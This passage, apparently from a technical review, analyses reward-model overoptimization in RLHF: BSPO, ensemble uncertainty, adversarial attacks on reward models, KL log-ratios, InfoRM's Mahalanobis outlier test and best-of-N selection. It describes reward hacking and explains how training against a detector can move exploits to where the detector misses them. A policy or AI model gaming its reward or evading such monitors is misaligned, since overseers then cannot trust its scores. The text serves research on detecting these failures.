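The proofs also assume that the trainer can compute exact values and pick the best token every time. In practice, Dai and colleagues modified PPO, which limits how much the policy changes at each step and trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the value of each unfinished text. They set the critic's target to −15 whenever the last token was unsupported.

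### How well support predicts the reward model's errors

To test the rule, Dai and colleagues collected the responses that a policy generated during ordinary PPO training, in three runs with different random seeds. They paired each response with the initial model's response to the same prompt and checked whether the reward model and the gold model preferred the same one.

| Run | Agreement, supported responses | Agreement, unsupported responses | Gap in points |
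|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.91% | 58.10% | 17.8 |
| 2 | 71.56% | 62.25% | 9.3 |
| 3 | 74.81% | 59.01% | 15.8 |

The main text reports only the first run, which has the widest gap. In all three runs, agreement on supported responses was close to the reward model's accuracy on held-out preference data. The share of unsupported responses, which the reward model judged poorly, rose during training.

The gap is large enough to matter, but support only weakly predicts individual errors. If half the responses were unsupported, the figures from the first run imply that the rule would flag 63% of the reward model's errors and 43% of its correct judgements, an AUROC of about 0.60. The reward model would still have compared most of the flagged responses correctly.

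Part of the gap may also reflect when the responses were generated. Unsupported responses become more common late in training, when the policy has had more time to find responses that the reward model overrates. Comparing supported and unsupported responses from the same training step would separate the effect of timing from the effect of lacking support, much as Mittag and colleagues matched time steps for the simulated lander.

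Length is another possible cause. Responses under PPO grew to nearly the 512-token maximum, and a longer response has more chances to include an unsupported token. Dai and colleagues also tracked the average number of unsupported tokens per response, which rose sharply when ordinary training began to overoptimize and stayed low under BSPO. But this average would rise with length even if the rate per token stayed the same.

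Dai and colleagues trained the gold model on 57,000 UltraFeedback pairs, so a response that is unfamiliar to the reward model may also be unfamiliar to the gold model. Low agreement on such responses shows that the two models extrapolate differently, but the experiment counts each disagreement as the reward model's error.

### Results of training with BSPO

In the main experiment, Dai and colleagues used a gold model with 8 billion parameters to relabel 30,000 pairs. They then fitted reward models with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters and used each one to train Alpaca-7B. They compared BSPO with plain PPO, PPO with a KL penalty, a version of PPO that holds the reward near a chosen ceiling, and two methods that combine four reward models.

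The reward model's score rose under every method. The gold score kept rising under BSPO and ended highest at all three sizes, while under most other methods it eventually fell. BSPO also kept improving at KL distances where training with a KL penalty had already started to fail. The same pattern held when the researchers made 15% of the labels wrong, although every method reached a lower gold score. With a smaller preference dataset, the reward model was less accurate, and plain PPO began to overoptimize earlier.

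A second experiment avoids the problem with the gold model. Dai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model directly on UltraFeedback's labels and used GPT-4o instead of human judges to compare the resulting policies. The table gives each policy's win rate against the initial model and its Elo score, a rating computed from all the pairwise win rates. The worst-case method uses the lowest score from several reward models.

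| Policy | Win rate, step 79 | Win rate, step 158 | Elo, step 79 | Elo, step 158 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% | 1182 | 1164 |
| Worst-case ensemble | 53.2% | 51.8% | 1202 | 1195 |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% | 1225 | 1254 |

The initial model's Elo score was 1178, so plain PPO ended up worse than no training. BSPO was the only method that improved in the second half of training. A win rate of 61.5% is a moderate gain, and GPT-4o was the only judge. It is still better evidence than the gold scores, because GPT-4o did not help produce the labels for that reward model.

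They also compared BSPO with direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the policy to the preference pairs without using a reward model to score new responses. DPO beat the initial model 66% of the time but beat BSPO only 26% of the time. DPO avoids the reward model's errors on new responses, but it also doesn't search for responses better than those in the dataset, as BSPO does by exploring new combinations of supported tokens.

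### The threshold

By definition, a token is unsupported only if its probability is exactly zero, but a softmax never outputs zero. In practice, BSPO counts a token as unsupported if its estimated probability is 0.0001 or less.

Dai and colleagues tried five thresholds from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-7}$. The middle three worked about equally well, but the policy improved more slowly at the highest and lowest. They suggest that a high threshold rejects some ordinary tokens and a low one accepts some unfamiliar ones. With a lowest reward of −10, penalty values of −10, −15, −20 and −25 for unsupported tokens gave similar results.

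A threshold that looks tiny for one token can have a large effect on a whole response. Suppose that at each position the tokens below the threshold have a combined probability of 0.1%. A 200-token response drawn from the preference distribution itself would then contain at least one of them 18% of the time, and a 512-token response 40% of the time. If their combined probability were 1%, the figure for 200 tokens would be 87%. The experiments also used a sampling temperature of 1.2, which makes improbable tokens more common, so some unsupported tokens probably appeared by chance.

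This matters less for training than for detection. In training, BSPO lowers the value of the rare token itself, and an occasional mistake does little harm. But a developer who used the same rule to flag whole responses would have to adjust for their length.

### Harmful responses made of supported tokens

A response can pass the test and still be harmful, because the test measures only whether each token could plausibly come next, not whether the response is true or safe. For example, a language model may well give "nine" a probability above 0.0001 in "take nine tablets every four hours", even if the correct dose is two.

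The preference dataset also includes the responses that judges rejected. As defined, $b$ describes the whole dataset, so a rejected answer that is rude or false still adds to the set of supported tokens. The reward model is supposed to give such answers low scores, but it disagreed with the gold model about a quarter of the time on supported responses.

Token-level support is also a much looser condition than resemblance to the data. If every token in a 200-token response has a probability of 0.001, every token passes the support test, but the whole response has a probability of $10^{-600}$. Such a response combines supported tokens in a way that almost certainly never occurs in the dataset, and nobody has checked the reward model on it.

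The opposite mistake is also possible. If a correct technical term never appears in the preference data, BSPO assigns it a lower value than the worst response in the dataset. If a policy starts out far from the dataset, this penalty could affect much of its output and push it towards the style of the models that wrote the data, whether or not that style is better.

### Disagreement among reward models

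Another way to use preference data as a reference is to fit several reward models to it and see where their scores differ. The models extrapolate differently beyond the data, so the spread of their scores can serve as a novelty score without anyone having to define a distance from the dataset.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* credits Coste and colleagues (2023) with three ways of combining the scores. Mean aggregation averages them, worst-case optimization takes the lowest, and uncertainty-weighted optimization subtracts $\lambda$ times their variance from their mean. The table applies these methods to three invented responses, of which only A is good.

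| Response | Scores from four reward models | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.1 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 2.2, 1.8, 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| B | 6, 5, 5, −4 | 3.0 | −4.0 | 1.35 |
| C | 6, 6, 5, 5 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 5.5 |

The mean ranks B above A because three of the four models overrate B. Both cautious rules correct this. All three rules rank C first because all four models overrate it in the same way, and their low variance makes it look safe.

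According to *A Unifying Lens*, Coste and colleagues found that the cautious rules reduce reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in the same year, both for PPO and for choosing the best of several samples. They also found that the members of an ensemble can fail in the same way, so ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking", in the words of their paper's title.

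Ensemble members are likely to share errors because they usually have a lot in common. The four reward models in Dai and colleagues' ensembles used the same base model and training data and differed only in their random seed. If people in the dataset tended to prefer longer answers, all four would learn to reward length. In the main experiment, policies trained with the variance penalty produced responses that approached the maximum length, as did policies trained with plain PPO.

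Some ensembles save compute by sharing even more of the model, with several small scoring layers on top of one frozen language model. If the frozen model gives two different responses the same internal representation, each scoring layer gives both the same score, so the ensemble can't distinguish them. Li and colleagues' image classifier could not tell dogs from cats for the same reason.

### One formula for the combination rules

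*A Unifying Lens* derives the three rules from one formula. It treats the reward for a response as a random variable with distribution $p(r \mid x,y)$ and imagines an adversary who replaces $p$ with a less favourable distribution $P'$. The adversary pays a cost of $\beta$ times the KL divergence from $p$, where $\beta$ is the same coefficient as in the RLHF objective. The trainer then uses the lowest total that the adversary can reach:

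$$\tilde r = \inf_{P'}\big\{\mathbb{E}_{P'}[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(P' \,\|\, p)\big\} = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

When $\beta$ is very large, the penalty keeps the adversary from changing the distribution, and the formula gives the mean. When $\beta$ is close to zero, the adversary puts all the probability on the lowest score, which gives the worst-case rule. If $p$ is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the result is exactly $\mu - \sigma^2/(2\beta)$, which is the variance rule with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$.

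For response B, the formula gives 2.07 at $\beta = 10$ and −2.61 at $\beta = 1$, while the normal approximation gives 2.18 and −5.25. The value of −5.25 is too pessimistic, since it is lower than all four scores in the ensemble. The approximation goes this low because B's scores, three high and one very low, are far from normally distributed. For response C, the formula still gives 5.38 at $\beta = 1$, because penalizing the spread of the scores does not correct an error that every ensemble member shares.

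The paper also uses a standard model from control theory to give a Bayesian derivation of the same formula with the signs reversed, $\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/\beta}]$. This version raises the reward of uncertain responses, so penalizing disagreement is a choice to guard against the worst case. A developer who wanted to explore, for example to find responses worth labelling, might reward disagreement instead.

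Small ensembles also estimate the variance poorly. If the scores are normally distributed, the relative error for $K$ models is about $\sqrt{2/(K-1)}$, or 71% for five models. Reducing it to 20% would take 51 models. The paper still recommends the normal approximation for small ensembles, because such ensembles estimate the finer details of the distribution even less reliably. Its main argument is theoretical and doesn't include a training experiment.

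### Comparing ways to measure uncertainty

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty. Two are ensembles, one with several scoring layers on a fixed language model and the other with several lightly retrained copies of the language model. A third switches off random parts of one network and measures how much the score varies.

The fourth, a Bayesian linear layer, turns the implicit distance from the preference data into an explicit one. It computes the reward from the response's internal representation $z$ and the uncertainty from

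$$u(x,y) = \sqrt{z^{\top}H^{-1}z}, \qquad H = \lambda I + \sum_{\text{pairs}} (z_w - z_l)(z_w - z_l)^{\top}$$

where $z_w$ and $z_l$ represent the preferred and rejected responses, and $\lambda$ is now a small constant that keeps $H$ invertible. As in the Mahalanobis distance, features that varied little in the reference data count for more, but here the variation is between the two responses in each pair. If every response in the dataset has the same value for some feature, the differences are zero and the layer learns nothing about that feature, however many pairs there are.

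*RewardUQ* trained these models on three preference datasets and tested them on RewardBench, a fixed collection of response pairs. Its main measure rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones. A prediction counts as confident if the plausible ranges for the two responses' scores don't overlap.

The Bayesian layer did best in most settings, but an ensemble of scoring layers beat it when both were trained on UltraFeedback. Model size and the choice of starting model mattered more than the method. The two methods that keep the language model fixed improved greatly when they started from a network already trained as a reward model on about 26 million preference pairs. Starting from this network also changes the reference, because the representation then depends on those pairs as well as on the dataset at hand.

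Each reward model's zero point is arbitrary, so two models can make the same prediction for every comparison and still differ by, say, three points on every response. An ensemble's measured disagreement would then be high even where its members' predictions match. To prevent this, *RewardUQ* adds a term to the ensembles' training loss that keeps scores centred on zero.

The comparison used fixed pairs and no reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show which method would remain most reliable when a policy is trained to get high scores.

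### Searching for responses that reward models disagree about

Bukharin and colleagues tested whether disagreement between two reward models, trained on the same data with different random seeds, identifies bad responses. The correlation between disagreement and the gold score was −0.05 for samples from the SFT model, so disagreement carried almost no information about their quality. It was −0.70 for responses that the researchers had deliberately made unfamiliar.

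A penalty on disagreement may therefore add mostly noise early in training, when the policy is still close to the SFT model. The second correlation partly reflects the second reward model's ability to give bad responses low scores. All the unfamiliar responses had high scores from the first model, so a large disagreement meant a low score from the second.

Bukharin and colleagues produced those responses by training an adversarial policy with reinforcement learning. The policy earned a high reward for responses that the first (target) reward model scored above the average SFT response and the second scored very low. They kept only the responses on which the two models' disagreement was more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for SFT samples. The method uses two references, the preference data used to train the reward models and the SFT samples used to set the threshold.

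In the simulated test, an attack counted as a success if the target's score was above average and the gold score was more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. The method succeeded on all 128 test prompts. Ordinary overoptimization, with three times the usual number of training steps, succeeded on 1.3%. A version that weighted the two reward models equally, and so looked mainly for disagreement, had a success rate of 16% on the training prompts, compared with 93% for the full method. Disagreement alone was a poor guide to low quality, even when a policy searched for it.

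They also attacked three leading public reward models. The table shows how often each judge preferred an ordinary response to the adversarial one that the reward model had scored higher.

| Reward model | Human judges | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B | Example of a weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | Repeating the prompt |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% | Gibberish in the middle of a long text |
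| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% | No punctuation |

Each reward model had its own weakness, and the attacks transferred weakly or not at all to the others. This is limited evidence in favour of ensembles, because the search looks for responses that one model overrates and another does not. It can't measure how often reward models share an error. Some of these attacks might well pass BSPO's token test. A response without punctuation, for example, may consist entirely of common words in a plausible order and so count as supported.

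Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 adversarial responses to the preference data, each paired with a preferred, better-than-average SFT response. They trained a new reward model from scratch on this data. After two rounds of this, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained with the new reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as under ordinary RLHF, although their best performance in the simulated test was only slightly higher. Adding more than about 1,000 examples made the results worse, possibly because the examples were too similar.

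This procedure adds training data in regions where the reward model used to fail, but no person judges the new pairs. The labels rest on the assumption that a response with high disagreement and a low second score is bad. The attack tests support this assumption for most of the examples. The procedure takes about 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that it misses any bad response that all the reward models rate highly.

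## Supervised fine-tuning samples as the reference

SFT samples are easier to collect than human preferences. Policy training usually starts from the SFT model, so distance from that model's responses also shows how far training has moved the policy. The KL penalty is the most common way to limit this movement, and the same calculation can give each response a novelty score.

### The log-ratio of one response

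The KL divergence is an average over the policy's responses. Before the averaging, each response has its own log-ratio:

$$\ell(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_{t}\big[\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big]$$

A positive log-ratio means that training made the response more probable. In an example from Miao and colleagues, a policy padded an answer about Christmas traditions with several lines of good wishes. Suppose the SFT model adds such an ending to one answer in 1,000 and the trained policy adds it to 80% of them. If training doesn't change the probability of the rest of the answer, the log-ratio for the whole answer is ln(0.8/0.001), or about 6.7 nats.

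The novelty score needs the frozen model because $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$, computed from the policy alone, is low for whatever the policy now tends to write. In the example, this score for the ending falls from 6.9 nats before training to 0.2 afterwards, so the phrase looks more familiar as training reinforces it. Ren and colleagues' summarizer gave high probability to its stock copyright sentence for a similar reason.

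The average of $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$ over the policy's own responses is the policy's entropy, which often falls during training. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe for reasoning models from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes early runs in which entropy dropped quickly and some groups of sampled responses became nearly identical. In those runs, a novelty score computed from the live policy would have fallen while the policy moved away from its starting point. A frozen copy of the policy gives a fixed reference, but the measured movement resets to zero if developers replace the copy with a newer checkpoint.

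### Movement and reward-model error

A high log-ratio doesn't show that the reward model is wrong about a response, and the formula for the best possible policy explains why. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) notes that the KL-penalised objective has an exact solution $\pi^*$, which can be rearranged to express the reward in terms of the policy. In the notation used here,

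$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{R(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt. Suppose two responses to the same prompt both have a reward of 4, one because it is good and the other because the reward model overrates it. Under the optimal policy they have the same log-ratio, so the log-ratio can't tell them apart. Real training stops short of this optimum, which loosens the relation, but the log-ratio still contains no new information about human judgement.

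Length also affects the score. If training makes each of 300 tokens 3% more probable, perhaps through a harmless change of style, the log-ratio is about 8.9 nats, which is higher than for the padded ending. The reward model can also be wrong about outputs whose probability hasn't changed. For example, a false statement that the SFT model often generates and the reward model scores highly has a log-ratio near zero at the start of training.

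The penalty can still reduce overoptimization by keeping the policy from going far in any direction, including the wrong ones. *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested several penalty strengths in a simulation with a policy of 1.4 billion parameters, a gold model of 7 billion, and preference labels of which a quarter were deliberately wrong. Initial increases in the strength $\beta$ made training more stable, but values above 0.001 lowered the final gold scores. With real human preference data, 0.001 was again the best of five strengths between 0.0001 and 0.1. The best strength depends on the scale of the rewards, so a developer has to find it by trial.

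### Reasoning training without the penalty

*DAPO* removes the KL penalty. It argues that RLHF is meant to adjust a model's behaviour while keeping it close to its starting point, but a model learning to write long chains of reasoning may have to move far from it. The recipe raised a 32-billion-parameter base model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a maths competition, from near zero to 50%.

It also replaces the reward model with a rule that gives 1 if the final answer matches the known one and −1 otherwise, and it rewrites the problems so that every answer is a whole number, to avoid mistakes in reading answers. Strange reasoning doesn't change whether the final answer is correct, so movement away from the frozen model is no longer a sign that the score may be wrong. The argument for dropping the penalty is much weaker when a learned reward model gives the scores.

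*DAPO* keeps PPO's clipping, which limits how much one batch of responses can change the policy but doesn't keep the policy near any fixed model. A token with a probability of 0.01 can rise to about 0.0128 in one batch, and the next batch's limit is relative to the new value. After 18 batches at the limit, the probability would be about 0.85.

*UloRL* (2025), a method for training on very long outputs, also drops the penalty, but *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes REINFORCE++ and the Kimi team's method, which both keep a penalty.

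Even without a penalty, the outputs may be less novel than the distance suggests. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared models trained on checkable maths, coding and visual problems with their base models. It measured pass@k, the share of problems solved in at least one of $k$ attempts. The trained models scored higher with one attempt, but the base models scored higher with many.

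For example, suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, while the trained model always solves 70% of the problems and never solves the rest. The base model's score rises from 5% with one attempt to 99.4% with 100 attempts, while the trained model's score stays at 70%.

The paper also analysed how probable the trained models' reasoning was under the base models, and concluded that the base models could already produce it. If so, training mainly changed how often each line of reasoning appears. A solution that the base model writes 2% of the time and the trained model 90% of the time has a log-ratio of 3.8 nats, yet 200 samples from the base model would include about four like it. A detector whose reference included enough base-model samples would treat that solution as familiar.

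The conclusion is still contested, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims the opposite in its title. The conclusion also concerns tasks with checkable answers, so it doesn't show that a policy trained on a learned reward model produces only responses its starting model would write.

### A reward model with an information bottleneck

The log-ratio counts changes in token probability whether or not they affect the reward. Miao and colleagues instead compare responses in the internal representation of InfoRM, a reward model they designed to discard details irrelevant to human preferences.

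InfoRM has two parts. An encoder, built on a language model, turns a prompt and response into a mean and a standard deviation for each of 128 or 256 numbers, and then draws a vector $s$ at random from those normal distributions. A small network $g$ computes the reward from $s$ alone. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(g(s_w)-g(s_l)\big) - \kappa\,\big(\mathrm{KL}_w + \mathrm{KL}_l\big)\Big]$$

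The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry objective. $\mathrm{KL}_w$ and $\mathrm{KL}_l$ measure how far the encoder's distributions for the preferred and rejected responses are from a standard normal, and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the bottleneck.

An entry of $s$ with mean $m$ and standard deviation $v$ adds $\tfrac12(m^2 + v^2 - 1 - \ln v^2)$ to the KL term. An encoder that ignores the response can output a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which adds nothing. Recording a detail precisely, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, adds 3.8 nats. With $\kappa = 0.1$, that detail has to improve the first term by more than 0.38 to be worth keeping, so details that don't help predict preferences tend to disappear from $s$.

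Miao and colleagues tested whether the bottleneck helps by comparing InfoRM with standard reward models built on four language models. On held-out pairs from the training datasets, accuracy differed by less than half a point in seven of eight comparisons. On four other benchmarks, InfoRM was always more accurate, by 0.4 to 6.2 points. Policies trained with InfoRM also wrote shorter responses, which suggests that it learned less of the usual bias towards length.

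The bottleneck addresses one of the problems that Li and colleagues found in image detectors, where irrelevant features obscured the useful ones. But it can also make some errors harder to detect. If people's choices in the preference data never depended on whether a date was correct, the bottleneck may discard that information. A response with a wrong date could then have almost the same representation as one with the right date.

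### Flagging outliers from the SFT cloud

The representations of SFT responses form a cloud when plotted, and a policy's response may lie inside or outside it. The 2024 version of the method grouped the policy's responses into clusters, measured the distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest SFT response, and added up the distances weighted by cluster size. This index has no natural threshold, since its value doubles if there are twice as many responses in the same places. Miao and colleagues therefore looked for jumps in the index, and proposed stopping training when it changes by more than ten times its average earlier change.

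The 2025 extension replaces the index with a statistical test in four steps.

1. Run SFT responses through InfoRM, and compute the mean and covariance of their representations.
2. For each of the policy's responses, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance $d_i^2$ from that mean.
3. Compute the p-value $p_i$, the probability that an SFT response would be at least this far away. Assuming normally distributed representations, it comes from a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per dimension.
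4. Flag the response if $p_i$ is below a chosen level $\alpha$, such as 0.01.

The share of flagged responses is the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability:

$$\mathrm{MOP} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\,[\,p_i < \alpha\,]$$

With 128 dimensions, squared distances average 128 with a standard deviation of 16, and the 1% threshold is about 168. A response with a squared distance of 150 has a p-value of about 0.09 and passes, but the test flags one at 180, which has a p-value of about 0.002.

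If the normal assumption holds, the test also flags 1% of ordinary SFT responses. The threshold is by definition the value that 1% of their squared distances exceed, so

$$P(p_i < 0.01) = P(d_i^2 > 168) = 0.01$$

A developer who tests 1,000 fresh SFT responses can expect about ten flags, and usually between four and sixteen. A MOP of 1% is therefore the normal starting value, and 3% in a batch of that size would be unusual.

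Real representations may not be normally distributed, so Miao and colleagues keep only the SFT responses inside a high-probability region to make them fit approximately. This can raise the false-alarm rate. If the filter removed the outermost 5% of SFT responses, and all of them lay beyond the threshold fitted to the rest, the test would flag about 6% of the SFT model's unfiltered responses. Miao and colleagues also apply a mapping to the representations to make hacked responses stand out more, so the distances depend on that mapping as well as on InfoRM.

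A developer can avoid assuming a normal distribution by setting aside some SFT responses, as in conformal prediction, and ranking each new response's distance among theirs. If a new response is farther out than 995 of 999 set-aside responses, its p-value is 5/1,000, whatever distribution the SFT responses follow.

### Outliers and reward hacking during training

Miao and colleagues tested the method on Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, with prompts from 15 datasets. They fine-tuned each model on ShareGPT, a public set of chatbot conversations, and trained the reward models on Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless responses. They then trained policies with PPO. To label which responses were reward hacking, they used GPT-4, instructing it to look for severe repetition, excessive caution and straying from the question.

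Plots for all four models show the hacked responses far outside the cloud of SFT samples and the other RLHF responses mostly inside it. When a standard reward model was used for training, MOP stayed low at first and then rose sharply as outliers appeared. On Llama2-7B, the groups overlapped heavily under Euclidean distance, and cosine distance was close to zero for nearly every response. Outliers in the standard reward model's own representation did not reliably correspond to hacking, so the method requires InfoRM or something similar.

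The runs with a standard reward model are the best evidence that MOP detects hacking. InfoRM did not supply the reward in those runs, so training did not directly push its distances up or down. GPT-4 labelled the responses without access to the distances, so the agreement between its labels and the distances is between two separate measurements.

But GPT-4 checked only for conspicuous faults. A response that flatters the user, or confidently states something false, would count as normal unless it also had one of the three faults. Repetition and pointless refusals probably change many features of a response, which would make them easier to detect by distance. A human review of random responses from both inside and outside the cloud would show how many other faults the test misses.

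### SFT responses as an unvalidated reference

A response inside the cloud resembles what the SFT model writes, but that is little evidence of the reward model's accuracy unless someone has checked the reward model on SFT responses. The standard reward models in these experiments matched 70% to 75% of human choices on held-out Anthropic pairs. Those pairs contain responses from other models, so the figures don't directly apply to models fine-tuned on ShareGPT.

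Miao and colleagues argue theoretically that distance from the cloud reflects the reward model's uncertainty. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of the entries of $s$, and that the true weights lie in a region around the estimated ones. A feature's weight is less certain if paired responses rarely differ in that feature, as with the Bayesian layer in *RewardUQ*. The lowest reward that any weights in the region allow is the estimated reward minus a multiple of a Mahalanobis-type distance.

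To replace the differences between paired responses with SFT responses, they assume that the SFT model wrote both responses in every pair independently. The covariance of the differences is then twice the covariance of SFT responses, and the two distances differ only by a constant factor. The assumption held in their 2024 simulation, where the SFT model wrote the pairs. It may not hold in the 2025 experiments, where the preference data came from Anthropic and the SFT data from ShareGPT.

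If the SFT responses don't resemble those in the preference data, the distance can be too large or too small. Suppose that many Anthropic pairs contain one refusal and one direct answer, but the SFT model almost never refuses. A refusal will then look very unusual beside the SFT responses, even though the reward model was trained on many comparisons that involve refusals. Now suppose that half the SFT responses use bulleted lists and none of the preference pairs do. Lists will then look ordinary, even though nothing in the preference data shows whether people like them.

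A developer can fix the underlying problem at moderate cost by having people compare pairs of SFT responses and using those comparisons to measure the reward model's accuracy on the reference. SFT samples would then belong to the validated distribution, at least for the prompts tested.

### Improvement within the cloud

The test could also flag improvements, since a response must differ from the SFT model's to be better. Miao and colleagues answer that normal RLHF responses stay within the cloud of SFT responses, so the policy can improve without being flagged.

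Their linear assumption shows how much room. In that case,

$$d(s) \;\ge\; \frac{\lvert R(s) - \text{mean SFT reward}\rvert}{\text{standard deviation of SFT rewards}}$$

A response whose reward is three standard deviations above the SFT average must be at least three units from the centre. But with 128 dimensions, an ordinary SFT response is about 11 units away, and the threshold is about 13. If the other 127 directions stay typical, a batch in which every reward is three standard deviations above average has a MOP of only about 3%. The MOP rises to about 15% at five standard deviations and about two thirds at seven.

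This supports their argument that a policy can improve considerably without triggering the test. It also means that a policy can exploit the reward model to the same extent undetected, if the exploit changes only the features that raise the reward. The test works best on reward hacking that disturbs many features at once.

### Training against the distance

The same distance can serve as a penalty. Miao and colleagues subtract it from the reward, so that the policy maximises

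$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[R(x,y) - \eta\, d(x,y)\big]$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty. They recommend a value of 0.1, because MOP still rose late in training at lower values. GPT-4 then compared the resulting policies, judging each pair of responses twice with the order reversed. The table shows how often the policy with the distance penalty won and lost, in per cent. The remaining comparisons were ties, and every policy was trained with InfoRM.

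| Language model | No penalty, helpful prompts | No penalty, harmless prompts | KL penalty, helpful prompts | KL penalty, harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 28.2 – 24.2 | 39.2 – 16.3 | 57.0 – 13.0 | 30.0 – 24.2 |
| Llama3-8B | 25.8 – 20.8 | 43.6 – 17.9 | 62.4 – 16.8 | 32.0 – 26.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 31.5 – 19.4 | 42.0 – 20.3 | 50.7 – 15.9 | 33.3 – 27.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.5 – 28.1 | 34.8 – 19.6 | 51.2 – 17.0 | 31.6 – 27.5 |

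The distance penalty's gain over no penalty was mostly small on helpful prompts, where InfoRM had already removed the visible hacking, and larger on harmless prompts, where some hacking remained. The KL penalty came close to the distance penalty on harmless prompts but did much worse on helpful ones. Miao and colleagues attribute this weaker performance to the way the KL penalty restricts individual token probabilities, which prevents useful changes along with harmful ones.

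In a test with twice as many helpful prompts as harmless ones, intended to make hacking less likely, using the penalty beat using no penalty by only 8.7 points on harmless prompts. This is expected if the penalty helps mainly by suppressing hacking. The evidence depends heavily on GPT-4, which supplied both the win rates and the hacking labels, and Miao and colleagues acknowledge that its win rates change with the wording of the instructions.

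Policies trained with the distance penalty also had very low MOP values. This is weak evidence that they hacked the reward less, because the penalty directly trains them to keep the distance low. The table below illustrates this with three invented responses and $\eta = 0.1$.

| Response | Reward | Distance | Reward minus penalty | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 3 | 11 | 1.9 | No |
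| Exploit far from the cloud | 6 | 30 | 3.0 | Yes |
| Exploit inside the cloud | 5 | 11 | 3.9 | No |

Without the penalty, training favours the exploit with a reward of 6, and MOP rises as the policy adopts it. The penalty makes training favour the exploit inside the cloud instead, and MOP stays near 1% even though the policy still produces bad responses. A distance penalty can therefore remove hacking or move it to where the detector misses it, and MOP looks the same in both cases.

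A KL penalty affects the usefulness of KL divergence as a measure of risk in the same way. Using MOP to choose settings or decide when to stop training applies weaker pressure, because the policy receives no gradient from it, but it still favours runs in which the detector misses the hacking. Miao and colleagues, for example, stopped a standard training run when MOP rose, and the resulting policy had a higher win rate than one trained with a KL penalty. The win rate is the useful evidence because it wasn't used to decide when to stop.

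A developer who trains on one novelty score therefore needs another measurement that training doesn't use. This could be a distance in a different reward model's representation, though that model may have the same blind spots if it learned from the same preference data. Human judgements of a random sample of responses don't depend on either representation. The sample must include responses that the detector passed, because the penalty pushes any remaining exploits into that group.

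## Picking the best of many samples from an unchanged model

A policy trained against a distance penalty can shift towards exploits that the detector misses. Best-of-N sampling prevents this shift because it leaves the policy unchanged and only picks the highest-scoring of N responses. Every candidate is an ordinary sample from the same model, so any damage comes only from the selection.

### Overrating without novelty

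Suppose all the candidates for a prompt are equally good and equally familiar, and the reward model scores each one at its true value plus an independent error from a standard normal distribution. The highest-scoring candidate is then the one with the largest error. On average, the reward model overrates it by about 1.54 with 10 candidates, 2.51 with 100 and 3.24 with 1,000. No novelty detector could prevent this, because none of the candidates is novel.

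This is the optimizer's curse, which Prinster and colleagues also faced when choosing among policies. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies it in decision analysis, where an analyst ranks alternatives by their estimated values. In a correction to that paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) confirm that the expected disappointment shrinks as the alternatives' true values move further apart. When one candidate is much better than the rest, it wins regardless of its error.

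When all the candidates are equally good, selecting the one with the highest score doesn't hurt the user, but it misleads a developer who treats that score as an estimate of quality. The average winning score rises by 1.7 between N = 10 and N = 1,000, even though the selected responses are no better.

Suppose the true quality of the candidates also follows a standard normal distribution, independent of the errors. On average, half of the winner's score is then quality and half is error. With 100 candidates, the winner is 1.77 better than an average response, and the reward model overrates it by another 1.77. True quality keeps rising with N, so errors of this kind can't explain why accuracy sometimes falls as N grows.

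True quality falls only if the errors are concentrated in rare responses. Suppose one response in 1,000 is an exploit with a true quality of −3 and a higher score than every honest answer. The table shows the results for all three examples.

| N | Overrating, equal candidates | Winner's quality, varied candidates | Chance that an exploit wins | Winner's quality with exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
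| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 1% | 1.05 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 10% | 1.32 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 63% | −1.05 |

A detector could help in the last case if the exploits look different from ordinary responses. False alarms would also do less harm than they do for the photo service, which annoys a user each time it rejects a good picture. If a detector wrongly discards 5% of 512 candidates, about 486 remain to choose from, so little is lost unless it tends to discard the best ones.

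### How selection changes the distribution

Selection creates a new distribution over responses even though the policy stays the same. Let $u$ be the share of the policy's responses that score no higher than a given response. If no two responses have the same score and each has a tiny probability, best-of-N multiplies the probability of that response by

$$\frac{\pi^{(N)}(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)} \approx N u^{N-1}$$

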